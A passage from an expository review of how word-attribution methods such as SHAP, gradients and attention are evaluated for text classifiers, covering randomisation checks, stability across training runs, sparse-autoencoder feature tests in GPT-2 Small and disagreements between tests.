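Only SHAP clearly distinguished a trained model from an untrained one. With the gradient methods, a trained classifier shared about as many top words with an untrained classifier as with another classifier trained the same way.

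The overlap in the last column is less damning than it looks, because some of it is due to the set-up. Zafar and colleagues randomised only the top layers of the "untrained" models and kept the transformer underneath, which already contained a great deal of information about words. The untrained model had exactly the same transformer as the trained one it was compared with, whereas the twin could differ in its last two transformer layers if training had adjusted them.

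Zafar and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the untrained models. For BERT on SST2, they had to remove 22% of the tokens in SHAP's order to change a trained model's prediction, against 61% in random order. For the untrained model, the figures were 26% and 49%. An untrained model still computes its output from the words, and a good method should find the words that drive that output, however arbitrary they are. Zafar and colleagues nevertheless count it as a failure that the scores beat random ones on a model that hasn't learned the task. The result is weaker evidence against SHAP than against the deletion test, because a set of weights can pass that test without marking any word that is informative about sentiment.

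### Agreement between runs

The two trained models gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of texts, which raises the separate question of whether their word scores should also agree. Zafar and colleagues expected them to, since otherwise two users could see different reasons for the same label on the same text.

Scores for larger units, such as sentences, are usually steadier than scores for words. *More Than Words* (2021) used SHAP to score sentences for two BERT classifiers with different starting values, and the top quarter of sentences was exactly the same in 53% of IMDB reviews. However, exact agreement is easier for sentences because a review has far fewer sentences than words.

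Attention weights can also be fairly stable. In *Explainable Authorship Verification in Social Media via Attention-based Similarity Learning*, Boenninghoff, Hessler and colleagues (2019) trained a network to decide whether the same person wrote two Amazon reviews. They ranked words by multiplying each word's attention weight by that of its sentence, then used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings between five training runs. The correlation was statistically significant for every review ($p \le 0.01$). They call the correlation high and take it as support for using the weights as indicators of "linguistic importance".

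Significance is a low bar in long texts. If two rankings of $n$ words are unrelated, tau varies around zero with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}.$$

The reviews average 282 tokens, which gives 0.04, so a tau of just 0.10 is significant at that level. The network also often marked the last sentence of a review. This tendency would make runs agree even if the last sentence had no special influence on the decision.

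Two edits that Boenninghoff and colleagues made by hand show that stability is a poor guide to influence. Their network measures the distance between two reviews and attributes them to the same author if it is below 2. Replacing "cuz" and "w/" with "because" and "with" lowered the attention on both words, as expected, but the distance hardly changed, from 1.66 to 1.68. Replacing "&" with "and" in another review also lowered the attention, but the distance rose from 1.60 to 2.30, which reversed a correct decision.

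Stable scores aren't necessarily faithful. A rule that weights every word by its number of letters is perfectly stable but has nothing to do with any model. Faithful scores can also be unstable. Two classifiers trained from different random starts can label nearly every review the same way even if one relies on "dull" and the other on "dreary", and faithful scores for them should differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention weights on SST barely changed between random starts, which is reassuring only if the models themselves were alike.

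*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) proposed a better measure. For each text, it computes how much two models' internal activations differ and how much their word scores differ, then correlates the two differences across all texts. A high correlation means that the scores change when the models' processing does. The measure is still rough because two networks can hold the same information in different neurons and so appear more different than they are.

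### Inserting sentiment into a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied the idea of a known answer to the inside of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of 32,768. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. A simple classifier then predicted sentiment from the features, and SHAP and other methods scored how much each feature contributed.

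They added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to SST2 sentences without sentiment words, and removed the sentiment word from SST2 sentences that had exactly one. They treated the features whose activity changed as the right answer. For insertions, a changed feature had a higher SHAP score than an unchanged one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For removals, this happened 52% of the time.

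Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that the methods detect the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence, perhaps because a removal shifts many features slightly. The design may add to the gap, because they read the features at the last token, and the inserted clause always came at the end of the sentence, whereas the removed word could be anywhere. The known answer was also imperfect, since only 70% of insertions and 77% of removals moved the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" in the expected direction.

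They also switched features off or turned them up, and measured the effect on the same preference. In the version with a non-linear classifier, the rankings by SHAP, integrated gradients and input-times-gradient correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The same rankings correlated with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and none reliably predicted their direction. Agreement between several methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. These results cover features at one layer of a small model, so they don't show how well the same methods rank words.

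### Do the tests agree with one another?

Atanasova and colleagues ran five kinds of test on three datasets and three types of network. Besides the comparison between models, they measured agreement with human rationales, the effect of masking the top words, whether the scores reveal how confident the model is, and whether texts that a model processes alike get similar scores. They found gradient-based methods best overall, which is useful to someone choosing a method but doesn't mean that the tests rank the methods in the same order.

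Even two tests with known answers can disagree. Poerner and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, which normally depends on the subject. Relevance propagation gave the subject the top score in 86% of correct predictions by a recurrent network. LIMSSE, which scored best on hybrid documents, did so in 67%, about the same as always choosing the word just before the verb (66%). It examines at most six words at a time, so it can't connect a verb to a distant subject. This weakness hardly matters for spotting "excellent" in a review, and the two tests disagree because they require different abilities.

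Other disagreements arise because papers use different formulas for integrated gradients. Bastings and colleagues multiplied the integrated gradient vector by the difference between the word's vector and the blank one, and on planted words this score did clearly worse than gradient length for BERT. Zafar and colleagues' deletion test gives the same ranking when it uses a similar product. They had to remove 74% of the tokens of an IMDB review to change BERT's prediction, compared with 46% for gradient length and 58% for a random order. Integrated gradients did better than gradient length when Zafar and colleagues used the length of the vector instead, which reduced the share to 39%.

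The formula doesn't explain every conflict. In Madsen and colleagues' retraining test, integrated gradients did better than plain gradients for RoBERTa on both SST and IMDB. But that test evaluates newly trained models, whereas a planted word shows what one existing model has learned to use. Planted words are therefore more relevant to a claim about which words a particular classifier depends on, as long as the claim is about cues as simple as the planted ones.
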